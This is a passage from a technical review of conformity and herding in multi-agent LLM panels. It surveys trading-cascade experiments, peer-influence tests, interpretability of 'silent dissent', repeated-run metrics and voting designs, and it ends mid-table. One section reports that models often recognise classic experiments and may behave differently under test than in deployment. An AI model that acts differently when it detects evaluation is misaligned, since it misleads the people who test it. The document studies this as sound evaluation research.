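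Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The human figures come from the 2009 study. In a later version, Hansen and Lee (2026) break the results down by model and by type of decision:

| Share of decisions | People, history fully in the price | Models, history fully in the price | People, history partly in the price | Models, history partly in the price |
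|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal both ways | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Same trade with either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Of these, trades with the crowd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |

In the first version of the experiment, everyone knew that something had happened to change the asset's value. The price rose after each purchase by as much as the purchase justified, so it already reflected all the information in the trading history. A trader's only advantage was the private signal, so following the crowd was not profitable on average. The models never herded. All their cascade trades went against the crowd, as did nearly half of the human participants' cascade trades.

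The models varied widely around their average. Llama 3 followed its own signal for both colours in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 71%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so in only 37% and 38%, less often than people. These two often acted on one colour and declined to trade on the other, so their decisions still depended on the signal.

The second version is more like a voting panel. The asset's value had only a 15% chance of changing. Traders who received signals knew that it had changed, but the program that set the price did not have this information, so it adjusted the price too little. Past trades then contained information that the price did not reflect, and a trader could profit by following the crowd even when their own signal pointed the other way. This opportunity arose in 36.6% of the models' decisions, and the models never took it.

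One example shows why. After four purchases, one sale and one round without a trade, the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. Those values are right only for someone who has seen no trades. Given the trading history, the asset was worth 96 with a white signal and 83 with a blue one, both above the price, so buying was right in either case. When Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify the models' explanations, it found that only 9.5% considered the trading history.

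The models avoided herding here by ignoring the other traders' decisions. This kept their own decisions informative but cost them money, as it does people who overrate their own signals. Their behavior also depended on the instructions. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, the models made the same trade whichever signal they received in 59% of decisions and followed the crowd profitably in 47%.

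The wording of the signals also affected decisions. The models followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad, but in only 50.8% when the colours were reversed. In another quarter of decisions with the reversed colours, they traded the wrong way on both signals. A builder who tests an agent with abstract colours may therefore learn little about how the same agent will treat a batch of letters.

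In the first version of the experiment in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, people were in cascades in about 20% of decisions, but most of their cascade trades did not follow the crowd. In the second version, people were in cascades in 12% of decisions. Summaries of the paper sometimes give only the 20% figure for people, alongside 0 to 9% for models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the same two figures and describes the early evidence on herding as mixed. It also notes that no experiment has yet tested whether agents defer more to others when a market is under stress.

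### Confidence and the way votes appear

In the legal task and the trading experiment, the models were told how accurate their signals were. On an ordinary question, an agent's private signal is its own reasoning, and its confidence varies from answer to answer. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, measured how this confidence affects conformity. They gave models multiple-choice questions and used the probability a model assigned to each option to measure its confidence in that option. They then showed the model one peer's answer and recorded how often it changed its own.

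Cho and colleagues chose the peer's answer from the model's own ranking of the options, rather than taking it from another agent with evidence of its own. On average over six sets of questions, the model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice, 29% when the peer gave the option the model ranked least likely, and 3% when the peer agreed with the model. Changes were most common when the model had little confidence in its own answer and already considered the peer's answer plausible.

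This is roughly how a Bayesian would behave, because an answer based on weak evidence should be easier to change. It also makes the rate of changed answers a poor measure of how conformist a model is, since the same model can look more or less conformist depending on how hard the questions are. When the peer's answer was the second choice, the rate was 58% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A fair comparison between two models needs questions on which they are equally confident, or a regression like the one above.

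The changes did not generally improve accuracy. When the peer gave the model's own second choice, accuracy fell significantly, mainly on factual questions. The peer's answer added no information about the truth beyond what the model already had, so switching to it could only replace the model's best guess with its next best one.

In further tests, Cho and colleagues varied how the peers appeared:

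- Models changed their answers slightly more often when the prompt described the peer as someone with a graduate degree (51%) than as someone with a high school diploma (46%), and more often when the peer was an expert in the subject of the question (55%) than in another subject (48%).
- When the prompt gave counts or percentages, models mostly kept their answer if more peers agreed than disagreed, and often changed it if the reverse was true. When it listed each peer's answer separately, three agreeing peers were often enough to make the model hold out, even against more who disagreed.
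- Adding each peer's reasons produced the most changes.
- Models changed more often if the disagreeing peers came first in the prompt, although the information was the same.

The last two results mean that the weight an agent gives the public history can change with format and order, even when the model stays the same. A builder therefore has to measure it with the format and order that the panel will use.

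Instructions had much less effect. In groups of five, each agent answered and could then revise its answer after seeing the other four. On the factual questions, the agents changed 55% of their answers whether the prompt asked them to be stubborn, asked them to be agreeable or did neither. Combining a graduate degree, reasons and putting disagreement first raised the share to 63%.

That combination also gave the highest accuracy, 29% compared with 18% for randomly varied formats, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the right amount of herding can help a group. This is hard to judge because they counted a group as correct only if all five agents gave the right answer, so anything that produces agreement on right answers raises the score. Even without seeing any peers, agents were unanimously right 23% of the time when they reasoned step by step and 4% of the time when they didn't. The agents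 that saw reasons may have gained more from the reasoning than from following one another.

### When a model recognises the experiment

All these prompts resemble famous experiments that are probably in the models' training data, so a model that recognises the set-up may reproduce the published result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 studies, from 350 papers, that use language models to imitate human groups. The audit gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the study was about. The models identified the purpose correctly in 65.2% of cases. They did better on studies of conformity and peer influence, failing in only 16.1% of cases.

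An earlier pilot with older models found a recognition rate of 50.8%, though on a smaller set of 39 papers, so more capable models may be harder to test with the classic designs. However, the models in the audit were asked directly what an experiment was for, and a model that can identify the purpose when asked may not do so during the task.

The audit also repeated the experiment by Cho and colleagues, but the tested agent had to infer its peers' views from a round-table discussion rather than being told how many had chosen each option. It then changed its answer significantly less often, and in some configurations the herd effect vanished. The comparison covered 2,152 observations and gave an odds ratio of 1.54. At that ratio, an agent that changes its answer 48% of the time when it sees counts would change it about 37% of the time after a discussion.

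That is a moderate reduction, and recognition is only one possible cause. The discussion also made the others' opinions harder to read, so the agent may have missed votes it would otherwise have followed. The result is also hard to reconcile with Cho and colleagues' tests, in which agents changed their answers most often when they saw each peer's reasons. A discussion normally contains reasons, so one would expect more changes after it. Neither study explains the difference.

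*The PIMMUR Principles* objects only to studies that draw conclusions about people, and it explicitly exempts studies of how a given group of machines behaves. If a panel shows each agent a count of earlier votes, a test that includes a count reproduces the agent's working conditions, and a change of answer in that test is a real property of the panel. For the contract panel, it doesn't matter whether people would have done the same.

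The audit's replication suggests that results from tests with vote counts may overstate conformity in a panel whose agents only talk, so the two settings need separate tests. An agent that recognises the experiment could also behave differently than it does at work, and a prompt about urns and coloured balls makes recognition likely. Past cases from the panel's own work, with the votes changed, look more like the real task.

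### What an agent that gives in still represents

An agent that switches to the others' answer may have accepted it, or may state it while its internal computation still points to its original answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tried to tell these cases apart by examining the network's internal activity. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to complete a sentence about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain.

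The agent first answered alone. Only questions that it answered correctly went on to the next round, so every switch to the peers' answer was a change from right to wrong, or a harmful revision. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. As it did, Ni and Zou applied the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that activity in a middle layer of the network is likely to lead to. They measured how often the original intermediate step, Spain in this example, ranked in the top 100 of the model's more than 128,000 possible tokens, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity.

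| Model | Gave in to three peers | Reading of the original step in agents that gave in | Gave in when their first answer was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% |

In three of the four models, many agents that adopted the majority's answer still represented the step that leads to the right answer. Llama barely did, but its reading rose to 0.25 when the agent's first answer was hidden. The models can therefore compute the step again from the question while stating the majority's answer.

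The last column matters most for testing. Qwen3.5-4B almost always kept its first answer when that answer was in view. When Ni and Zou replaced it with a note that the agent had submitted an answer, the model switched to the others' answer on nearly nine questions out of ten. Llama followed the others less often when its first answer was hidden. A test that leaves an agent's earlier answer in the prompt can therefore give a very misleading estimate of how often the agent will follow the others in a panel that removes it. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the model.

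A single peer changed these agents' answers in at most 10% of cases, far less often than the weights from the legal and medical tasks would suggest. In those tasks, however, the agent had one weak clue and each adviser was equally reliable, whereas here the agent knew the fact. More peers did not always have more influence. Gemma gave in to three peers 25% of the time but to five only 8%.

An agent may represent Spain without believing the answer is Madrid, so Ni and Zou tested whether this step still affected the answer by artificially strengthening it in agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated entity. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, and in the other two models the intervention had no effect. The analysis was exploratory, and they chose the most effective strength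 after seeing the results.

If agents that give in still hold traces of a better answer, a builder might hope to count those traces instead of the stated votes. Ni and Zou tried this in free debates among three copies of each model. They took each agent's latent vote to be the candidate answer that the lens ranked highest, and compared the most common latent vote with the most common stated one. After the first round of discussion, the stated votes were more accurate in every model:

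| Model | Stated votes correct | Latent votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 81% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 69% |

The latent votes probably had little to recover, because very few agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one in the first round on facts that the models knew (29 in Llama and between 2 and 6 in each of the others). The lens is also unreliable when it finds nothing. When agents were only following a coordinator's order to state a particular answer, readings of the original step still fell almost to zero in three models. A latent answer also comes from the same model as the stated one, so it can be wrong for the same reasons.

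Latent votes were more accurate than stated votes in one case. In the second and third rounds, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B's stated votes fell to 30% and 44%, while that of its latent votes stayed between 66% and 69%. Conformity did not cause this fall. Of 648 agents that were right after the first round, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given in that round, and only 2 adopted a peer's answer. Ni and Zou could not explain why the 414 agents switched.

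## Testing whether a group's result depends on its first answers

An agent's slight lean toward earlier votes can have a larger effect in a group, because every vote it changes becomes part of what the next agent sees. A single finished run isn't enough to tell whether this happened. When the contract panel votes ten to one, the count is the same whether ten agents each found no breach or a few did and the rest followed.

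To check whether a group's result depends on its first answers, a tester collects blind votes from the agents on a question, then runs the group on the same question many times, each time starting with an empty history. If the runs' results differ from the blind votes, seeing other votes changed the result. If the results also differ from one another by more than chance allows, they depend on how each run began.

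### Running the group again from zero

In the contract panel, the blind vote was seven to four for a breach. If Bayesian agents with the same letters as the panel vote in turn, they find a breach in 84% of shuffled orders and no breach in 16%. The panel's ten-to-one verdict of no breach came from one of the orders in that 16%.

Without the shuffling, the test could miss that the verdict depends on the first few votes. If the same agents always vote first and their letters always lead them to the same votes, every run ends in the same verdict, so the panel looks stable. A tester who can't change the order can insert different first votes and check whether the verdict follows them.

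A handful of runs is too few to test whether the result depends on speaking order. If 16% of speaking orders lead to the wrong verdict, ten runs will all be right 17% of the time, and twenty runs will all be right 3% of the time.

Adding agents to each run can't make up for having few runs, because agents that read the same history are affected by the same chance events in it. Eight runs of 720 agents each give eight observations of what the group does, not 5,760. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) make this argument for groups built from copies of one model in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They had eight copies of Qwen3-122B-FP8 discuss a budget in pairs for 30 rounds. Each copy filled in an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after the discussions. Summed over five traits, its answers shifted by about 0.9 points more than those of copies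 that had the same briefing but no discussion.

However, copies that worked alone and wrote just as much text shifted by about 0.7 points more than copies that did nothing, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Much of the drift may therefore come from writing a lot of text rather than from other agents. To attribute drift to the discussion, a tester needs a control group that does the same amount of work without it.

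Repeated runs are still necessary when the temperature is set to zero, which is meant to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five agents that discussed policy questions for 20 rounds and chose among three options. With GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero, the preferences of committees with identical prompts still diverged. On one health question, the distance between their average preferences grew by about half between rounds 3 and 20, even in the most stable type of committee.

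Shimao and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B on their own hardware, where they could make exact reruns produce identical results. They then gave the committee 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or formatting. On some questions, the committee's recommendation often changed between versions. Single rounds of independent judgment were usually less sensitive to the wording, though not on every question, so discussion tended to magnify existing differences. Runs can diverge like this without any agent ignoring its own evidence, so the result shows instability rather than a cascade. Harmless rewordings are therefore a useful addition to repeated runs, especially when exact reruns always agree.

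### Four measures

Suppose 100 agents vote in turn on which of three clauses the supplier broke. The tester has collected 200 blind votes and run the group three times.

| | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C | Divergence from blind votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind votes | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Run 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Run 2 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.34 |
| Run 3 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.09 |

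The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares lies from another. If p(i) is the share of option i in a run and b(i) is its share of the blind votes, then

D = sum over all options of p(i) × ln(p(i)/b(i))

For run 1, D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.20. D is zero when the shares are identical, but blind groups of this size would average between 0.01 and 0.02 by chance. If an option received no blind votes, D could be infinite, so testers usually add half a vote to every option first.

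Unpredictability measures how much the runs differ from one another:

U = average of |p(i) in one run − p(i) in another|, over all pairs of runs and all options

Clause A's share differs by 60, 10 and 50 percentage points between the three pairs of runs, an average of 40. The average is also 40 for clause B and zero for clause C, so U is 0.27. Runs always differ a little, so we compare U with the difference between two random halves of the blind votes, which would be only about 0.05. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), which studies 50 agents that talk freely, similarly compares how often patterns of contact recur across whole repeated worlds with the rate expected by chance.

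A group can have high divergence but low unpredictability. If all three runs had given clause A about 90% of the votes, seeing votes would have strengthened the group's existing preference, and the winner would not have depended on which clause happened to get the first votes.

The third measure is the correlation between early and later choices. Suppose the first ten agents split 7–2–1 in run 1, 3–6–1 in run 2 and 6–2–2 in run 3. Across the nine pairs of shares (three options in three runs), the correlation between the first ten agents and the other 90 is 0.98. A high correlation alone is weak evidence of influence, because early and late agents would also choose similarly if they all voted blind. The tester compares it with the correlation between the blind shares and the shares in the runs, which is 0.65. The ten early votes predict the outcome better than the 200 blind votes do, which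 would be very unlikely if later agents ignored the early votes.

The fourth measure, change over time, can show whether a group is correcting itself. Suppose the votes in run 2 were 6–40–4 in the first half and 14–30–6 in the second. Divergence falls from 0.54 to 0.19, so later agents are moving back toward the blind shares, although clause B still leads. When there are many options, a tester can instead compare the ranking in each half with the blind ranking, but this is less useful with only three, as here, because the ranking may stay the same even when the shares change a lot.

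For small groups that debate, the tester can record how often the starting majority wins. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) did this for groups that split two to one before debating and later became unanimous. Across three models, the majority's answer won on 73% to 83% of questions, and a wrong starting majority was the most common source of unanimous wrong answers. If agents kept copying a randomly chosen member until all agreed, the majority would win 67% of the time. The starting split matters, but much of its effect could come from the majority having more members.

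### Thirteen models recommend songs

Hashemi and colleagues used all four measures in their song experiment. They tested 13 models. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The other eight ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to Claude Haiku 4.5. A music generator produced 48 new songs, so no model could know from its training which ones were popular.

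Each agent saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts, which provided the independent baseline and a measure of each song's appeal. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, the titles appeared in random order, each with the number of earlier agents who had recommended it. Another eight worlds also showed these counts, but the titles were sorted from most to least recommended. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

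Every model diverged from its baseline in both conditions. The average divergence was about nine times the human level in the Music Lab data when agents saw only counts, and about four times that level when the songs were also ranked. Models without reasoning diverged further than reasoning models, by a factor of 2.4 with counts alone and 3.2 with ranking.

With ranking, a song's share of recommendations also differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points between random halves of the independent world. The difference between worlds is large, since the average song's share is only 2.1%.

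The next table shows how strongly a song's popularity correlates with its appeal, and how strongly its popularity among the first 30 agents correlates with its popularity among all later agents.

| Population | Counts only: appeal | Counts only: first 30 | Counts and ranking: appeal | Counts and ranking: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
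| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With counts alone, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than appeal did in every model except GPT-5, or 12 of the 13. With ranking, they did so in all 13. Among people, early choices were the better predictor only with ranking.

The models differ in kind, which the averages don't show. In GPT-5's ranked worlds, appeal accounts for about two thirds of the variation in popularity, so its agents conformed somewhat but their own taste still shaped the result. In Gemma 3 4B's ranked worlds, appeal accounts for about 1%, which is close to a cascade in the strict sense. To confirm a cascade, a tester would need to change a late agent's persona, keep the counts fixed, and check whether the agent's choices change.

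In 15 of 16 human worlds, popularity matched appeal more closely in the second half than in the first, so the groups usually corrected themselves. Among the models, the change went in different directions, and with ranking it averaged about zero. A change near zero can mean either that a population stayed close to its baseline and had little to correct, or that it moved away and did not return. The result is therefore more worrying for Gemma 3 4B than for GPT-5. Each world also had only 720 agents, and additional agents might still have corrected the early choices.

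Two changes to the set-up test how robust the findings are. Divergence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, when the temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0.7 in the eight models without reasoning. It fell from 1.19 to 0.75 across all 13 models when agents could read 12 songs instead of four. When agents can read only four, popular songs have the added advantage of being opened more often, since an agent can't recommend a song it never opens. A panel that votes yes or no on one question has no such limit, so the effects may differ in size there.

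### How far the comparison with people holds

The experiments behind the figures of nine and four times differ in more than their participants. People in Music Lab listened to songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked. The agents read lyrics, always sampled four and made recommendations. When counts were shown without ranking, people saw the songs in a grid and the agents saw them in a list. Hashemi and colleagues did not run their version of the experiment with people, and they describe the human data as a qualitative benchmark.

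The populations also differed before anyone saw a count. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when all songs are equally popular, averaged 0.45 in the independent worlds for models and 0.19 in those for people. Each population of agents used one model with different personas, so its members shared much of their taste. Groups that mix different models might behave differently.

When the songs were in random order, people strongly favoured those near the top of the list, but most models hardly did. List position may therefore explain more of the herding in the ranked human worlds than in the models' worlds, which probably makes the gap between people and models look smaller than it is. Comparisons among the models are more reliable than those with people, because all the models had the same songs, prompts and procedure.

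No song is the right answer, so the results show how strongly early choices can shape later ones, but not how often they lead a group to a wrong answer.

### Whether more capable models depend less on early answers

In the song experiment, models with higher scores on a general capability index diverged less from their baselines. The rank correlation was −0.85 with ranking and −0.55 with counts alone, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. With 13 models, the effects of capability and reasoning are hard to separate, since the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11. GPT-5 nano is a reasoning model, but it diverged more in the ranked worlds than some models without reasoning.

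An older study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), found the opposite in a different task, where agents repeatedly chose between two meaningless options while seeing everyone's current choice. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. These agents had no private signal to disregard, and following the majority was the only way to agree. The two findings are compatible, because a capable model could reasonably follow others in this task and rely on its own judgment when it has one.

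The more direct challenge is *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a position paper arguing that larger models make cascades worse. In its experiment, four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, judged 5,760 invented credit applications in turn. The small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. Models with 70 billion or more parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors.

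Agreement at that level does not by itself show a cascade. Llama 3.1 70B approved 83% of applications on average. Two agents that each approved 83% at random, without seeing each other's decisions, would agree on 72% of applications. Agents that share a model and read the same application will agree more often than that, perhaps nearly always. Seeing earlier decisions adds almost nothing to agreement if the agents already agree on 99.8% of applications when deciding independently, but it adds a lot if they agree on only 75%. The same problem affects the rate of corrected errors, because agents with correlated errors would make many of the same mistakes without any contact.

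Bajaj and colleagues also ran a parallel version in which the four roles decided independently, but they don't report how often those decisions agreed. They say the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each works alone, but give no figures. Even equal approval rates would not show that the roles agreed, since two agents can each approve 83% of applications and disagree about which ones.

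Their results on speaking order are better evidence. Across the 24 possible orders of the four roles, Llama 3.1 70B approved between 71.5% and 93.2% of the same applications. If the agents agreed almost perfectly in every order, some roles must have changed their decisions on at least a fifth of the applications depending on who came before them, which blind agreement can't explain.

But by the measure closest to a repeated-runs test, the larger models depended less on their starting point, as in the song experiment. Approval rates varied by 59 percentage points across orders for Llama 3.2 3B, and by about 21 for both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. These results do not support the claim that scale makes the problem worse. The comparison rests on one small and two large models, all from 2024, and Bajaj and colleagues tried only eight orders with Qwen. Neither experiment shows how current frontier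 models behave in a panel with private evidence and a right answer.

### Predicting a whole network from one agent

Repeated runs become expensive as a group grows. A cheaper approach is to measure how one agent responds to others and then calculate what a group of such agents would do. De Marzo and colleagues did this for their groups with a single number, β, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If m is the lead of the first option, meaning its share minus the other's, an agent chooses it with probability

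P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × m))

When 60% of agents favour an option, m is 0.2. At β = 0.5, the next agent picks that option 55% of the time, so the lead shrinks. At β = 2, the next agent picks it 69% of the time, and the lead grows until about 98% agree. For a small lead, the dividing line is β = 1, where the next agent's chance of picking an option about equals that option's current share. Van de Rijt used the same condition to decide whether an early lead among people would last.

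This calculation assumes that every agent sees the whole group. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, extended the approach to networks where each agent sees only its own contacts. They told the small model mistral:7b to act as a social media user seeking engagement, and asked whether it would share a political post that m of the k accounts it followed had supported. They repeated each question 200 times to estimate f(m,k), the probability of sharing.

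Whether the agent shared a post depended on both how many contacts it had and what fraction of them had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent almost never shared it. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

In their simulations, an agent reconsiders each time another contact shares, so its chances add up. By the time m contacts have shared, the probability that the agent has done so too is

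F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × … × (1 − f(m,k))

An agent with a 10% chance of sharing at each of three exposures has a 27% chance of sharing overall. To predict the spread, Baumann and Starnini start with the fraction of agents who share the post at the start. They calculate how many of the others would share if that fraction of their contacts were active, then repeat the calculation with the new, larger fraction until the fraction stops changing.

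When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, the agent shared it 82% of the time. Agents shared each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time under the same condition. In a large network where everyone has three contacts, a new sharer can pass a post to two others, so each sharer of the gun post would lead to an average of 1.64 new ones, and the post would keep spreading. For the other posts, the average would be at most 0.46, and they would soon die out unless many agents shared them from the start.

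The predictions closely matched full simulations with 1,000 agents on three kinds of network, including the fraction of initial sharers at which a post suddenly spread to most of the network. The predictions failed when Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over agents with different numbers of contacts. On the network with a few very well-connected agents, averaging changed the predicted final spread by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. Predictions based on a response measured in one large group were even less accurate in almost every case.

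The agents' simplicity helps explain why the full method succeeded. They had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so a complete table of f(m,k) describes everything they could respond to, as Baumann and Starnini point out. Baumann and Starnini tested one model with one prompt and four posts, and measuring each post took about two million queries. Describing an agent that remembers earlier discussions or reads its contacts' reasons would require a much larger table.

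For the contract panel, a table of how agents vote in each case is practical if they see only a running count. Across eleven turns, an agent can face 66 different counts. With two versions of its letters, one pointing to a breach and one not, there are 132 cases, which take 26,400 queries at 200 per case. The tester can then simulate any number of panels by drawing votes from the table, and compare the results with a few dozen real runs. If the simulated and real results differ, the agents are responding to something the table leaves out. If the agents can also see the order of earlier votes, there are 2,047 possible histories instead of 66 counts. If they read one another's reasons, the tester can no longer list the cases and has to run the whole group.

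## Choosing when agents see each other's votes

If tests show that a panel's agents follow earlier votes, the simplest remedy is to hide those votes until every agent has voted. A builder has four main procedures to choose from. In the first, the agents vote blind. In the second, they vote in turn and see a running tally. In the third, they vote blind, see the result and vote again. In the fourth, a program polls them blind, one at a time, and stops once one answer is certain to win.

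The table compares the four for the contract panel, with eleven Bayesian agents whose evidence is right 70% of the time.

| Procedure | Model calls | Panel is right | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 11 | 92.2% | Eleven independent votes |
| Running tally | 11 | 84.3% | A few independent votes, then copies |
| Blind vote, then revision | 22 | 92.2% | Eleven independent votes and every change |
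| Blind polling until six agree | 6 to 11, average 8.3 | 92.2% | Six to eleven independent votes |

A running tally saves no calls compared with a blind vote, and it is slower because each agent must wait for the one before it. Revision doubles the number of calls and can't change the verdict on this panel, because all the evidence is equally strong and every agent that sees a seven-to-four result joins the seven.

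A second vote can improve the decision only if some agents have stronger evidence than others and the agents with weaker evidence are the ones that change their votes. After a six-to-five split, the result reverses if one unsure agent on the winning side switches. The builder should still keep a record of the blind first votes, because a unanimous second vote doesn't show whether the first was eleven to zero or six to five.

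### People who vote with a count in view

Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, compared voting with a running tally in view to voting independently. They cite earlier experiments showing that groups do better when people vote independently and then revise their votes. They argue that social influence instead harms the group when people vote in sequence from the start, because early mistakes can spread before the group has collected enough independent votes.

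Their laboratory experiment had eight sessions and 30 two-choice questions. The questions covered art, history, geometry and equations, and some asked which of two shapes was larger. In one condition, 94 people (about a dozen per session) could see how many earlier voters had chosen each answer. In the other, people voted without seeing this count.

The main analysis used the 25 questions that most people answered correctly on their own. The session results in Frey and van de Rijt's appendix add up to 179 correct majorities out of 200 without the count and 160 out of 200 with it. The count therefore nearly doubled the share of wrong majorities, from 10.5% to 20%. The independent groups had more correct majorities in seven sessions and the same number in the eighth.

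Individual votes became more accurate when people saw the count. The same happens on the contract panel, where agents in a cascade are right more often than agents working alone, but when they are wrong, they are wrong together. A builder who measures only the agents' average accuracy could therefore conclude that showing the count helps.

Frey and van de Rijt then ran the experiment online with groups of 15 and 100. In long sequences, groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities on hard questions persisted. Their model explains the difference. If d is the share of people who answer wrongly on their own, p is the share of earlier votes that are right and s is the strength of social influence, then

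log-odds of a right vote = ln((1−d)/d) + s × (2p − 1)

In the simulations, the strength s averaged 3. At that strength, a question that 30% of people get wrong on their own has only one stable outcome, in which almost everyone is right. A question that 40% get wrong also has a second stable outcome, in which only 19% are right. A few early votes that happen to be wrong can lead the group to this second outcome, and later votes keep it there.

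The result reverses for questions that most people get wrong on their own. Groups of 100 reached a correct majority on these questions 9% of the time when members answered independently and 30% of the time when they saw a running count. The count makes the result depend more on chance, which can help when the blind majority is almost sure to be wrong. The evidence for this reversal is weaker because each online participant saw only about three such questions, and the count made no difference in online groups of 15. Even so, before relying on a blind majority, a builder should check on past cases that a single agent is right more than half the time.

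Neither experiment let people revise their votes. In *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, Yang and Grenier compare the two procedures in a mathematical model. Each simulated person mixes an independent judgment with a tendency to follow the majority. When that tendency is strong, groups of 100 can settle on the wrong answer with either procedure, but they do so less often if everyone votes independently before revising.

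Sample size explains most of this. If 60% of people would answer correctly alone, the first three votes favour the wrong answer 35% of the time, whereas 100 blind votes do so only about 2% of the time. People who revise after a full blind vote are therefore much less likely to follow a majority that is wrong by chance, though they can still be misled when most people would answer incorrectly alone. Yang and Grenier cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues (2022) in which social influence tended to raise accuracy if more than half the group was right at the start, and lowered it otherwise.

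### Models that see earlier votes

In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a visible vote tally on a group of four agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents answered questions from GPQA-Diamond. At each step, an agent could propose an answer or vote for one already proposed, and any new answer restarted the vote.

The answer that received the first vote won on 54.1% of questions when agents could not see earlier votes and on 67.8% when they could, a difference of about 27 of the 198 questions. Even with hidden votes, a rate above one half is unsurprising, because a good answer tends to attract both the first vote and later ones. But the increase suggests herding, and some agents cited an answer's existing majority as a reason to vote for it.

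The effect of visible votes on accuracy is unknown. With hidden votes, the group answered 87.4% of questions correctly, compared with 85.9% for the best single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tian and colleagues don't report the group's accuracy with visible votes. They warn that a visible tally can cause premature consensus, but they don't measure how often such a consensus was wrong.

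The loss may have been small. Each of these models was right on at least 68% of the questions when working alone, so several agents must often have proposed the same option, in which case a different winner would not have changed the group's answer. The visible tally also included each voter's reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the votes from that of the reasons.

### Sharing assessments before a private vote

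*POIROT* provides the accuracy figures that the orchestration study lacks. In it, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the agents in a failed multi-agent system to work out which component had caused the failure. Each agent reviewed the session and wrote a report on its own and the others' behaviour, naming any suspects. It then voted in private and could name more than one component. In one condition, agents voted without seeing each other's reports, while in another they first read a summary of all the reports.

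One of the test systems, TradingAgents, has twelve agents that analyse a stock and decide whether to trade it. The experimenters ran 102 sessions with each model and planted a fault in one agent per session. One such fault made an analyst invent a corporate scandal.

| Model | Group right, own report only | Group right, all reports read | Unanimous, own report only | Unanimous, all reports read |
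|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.3% | 36.3% | 0% | 55% |
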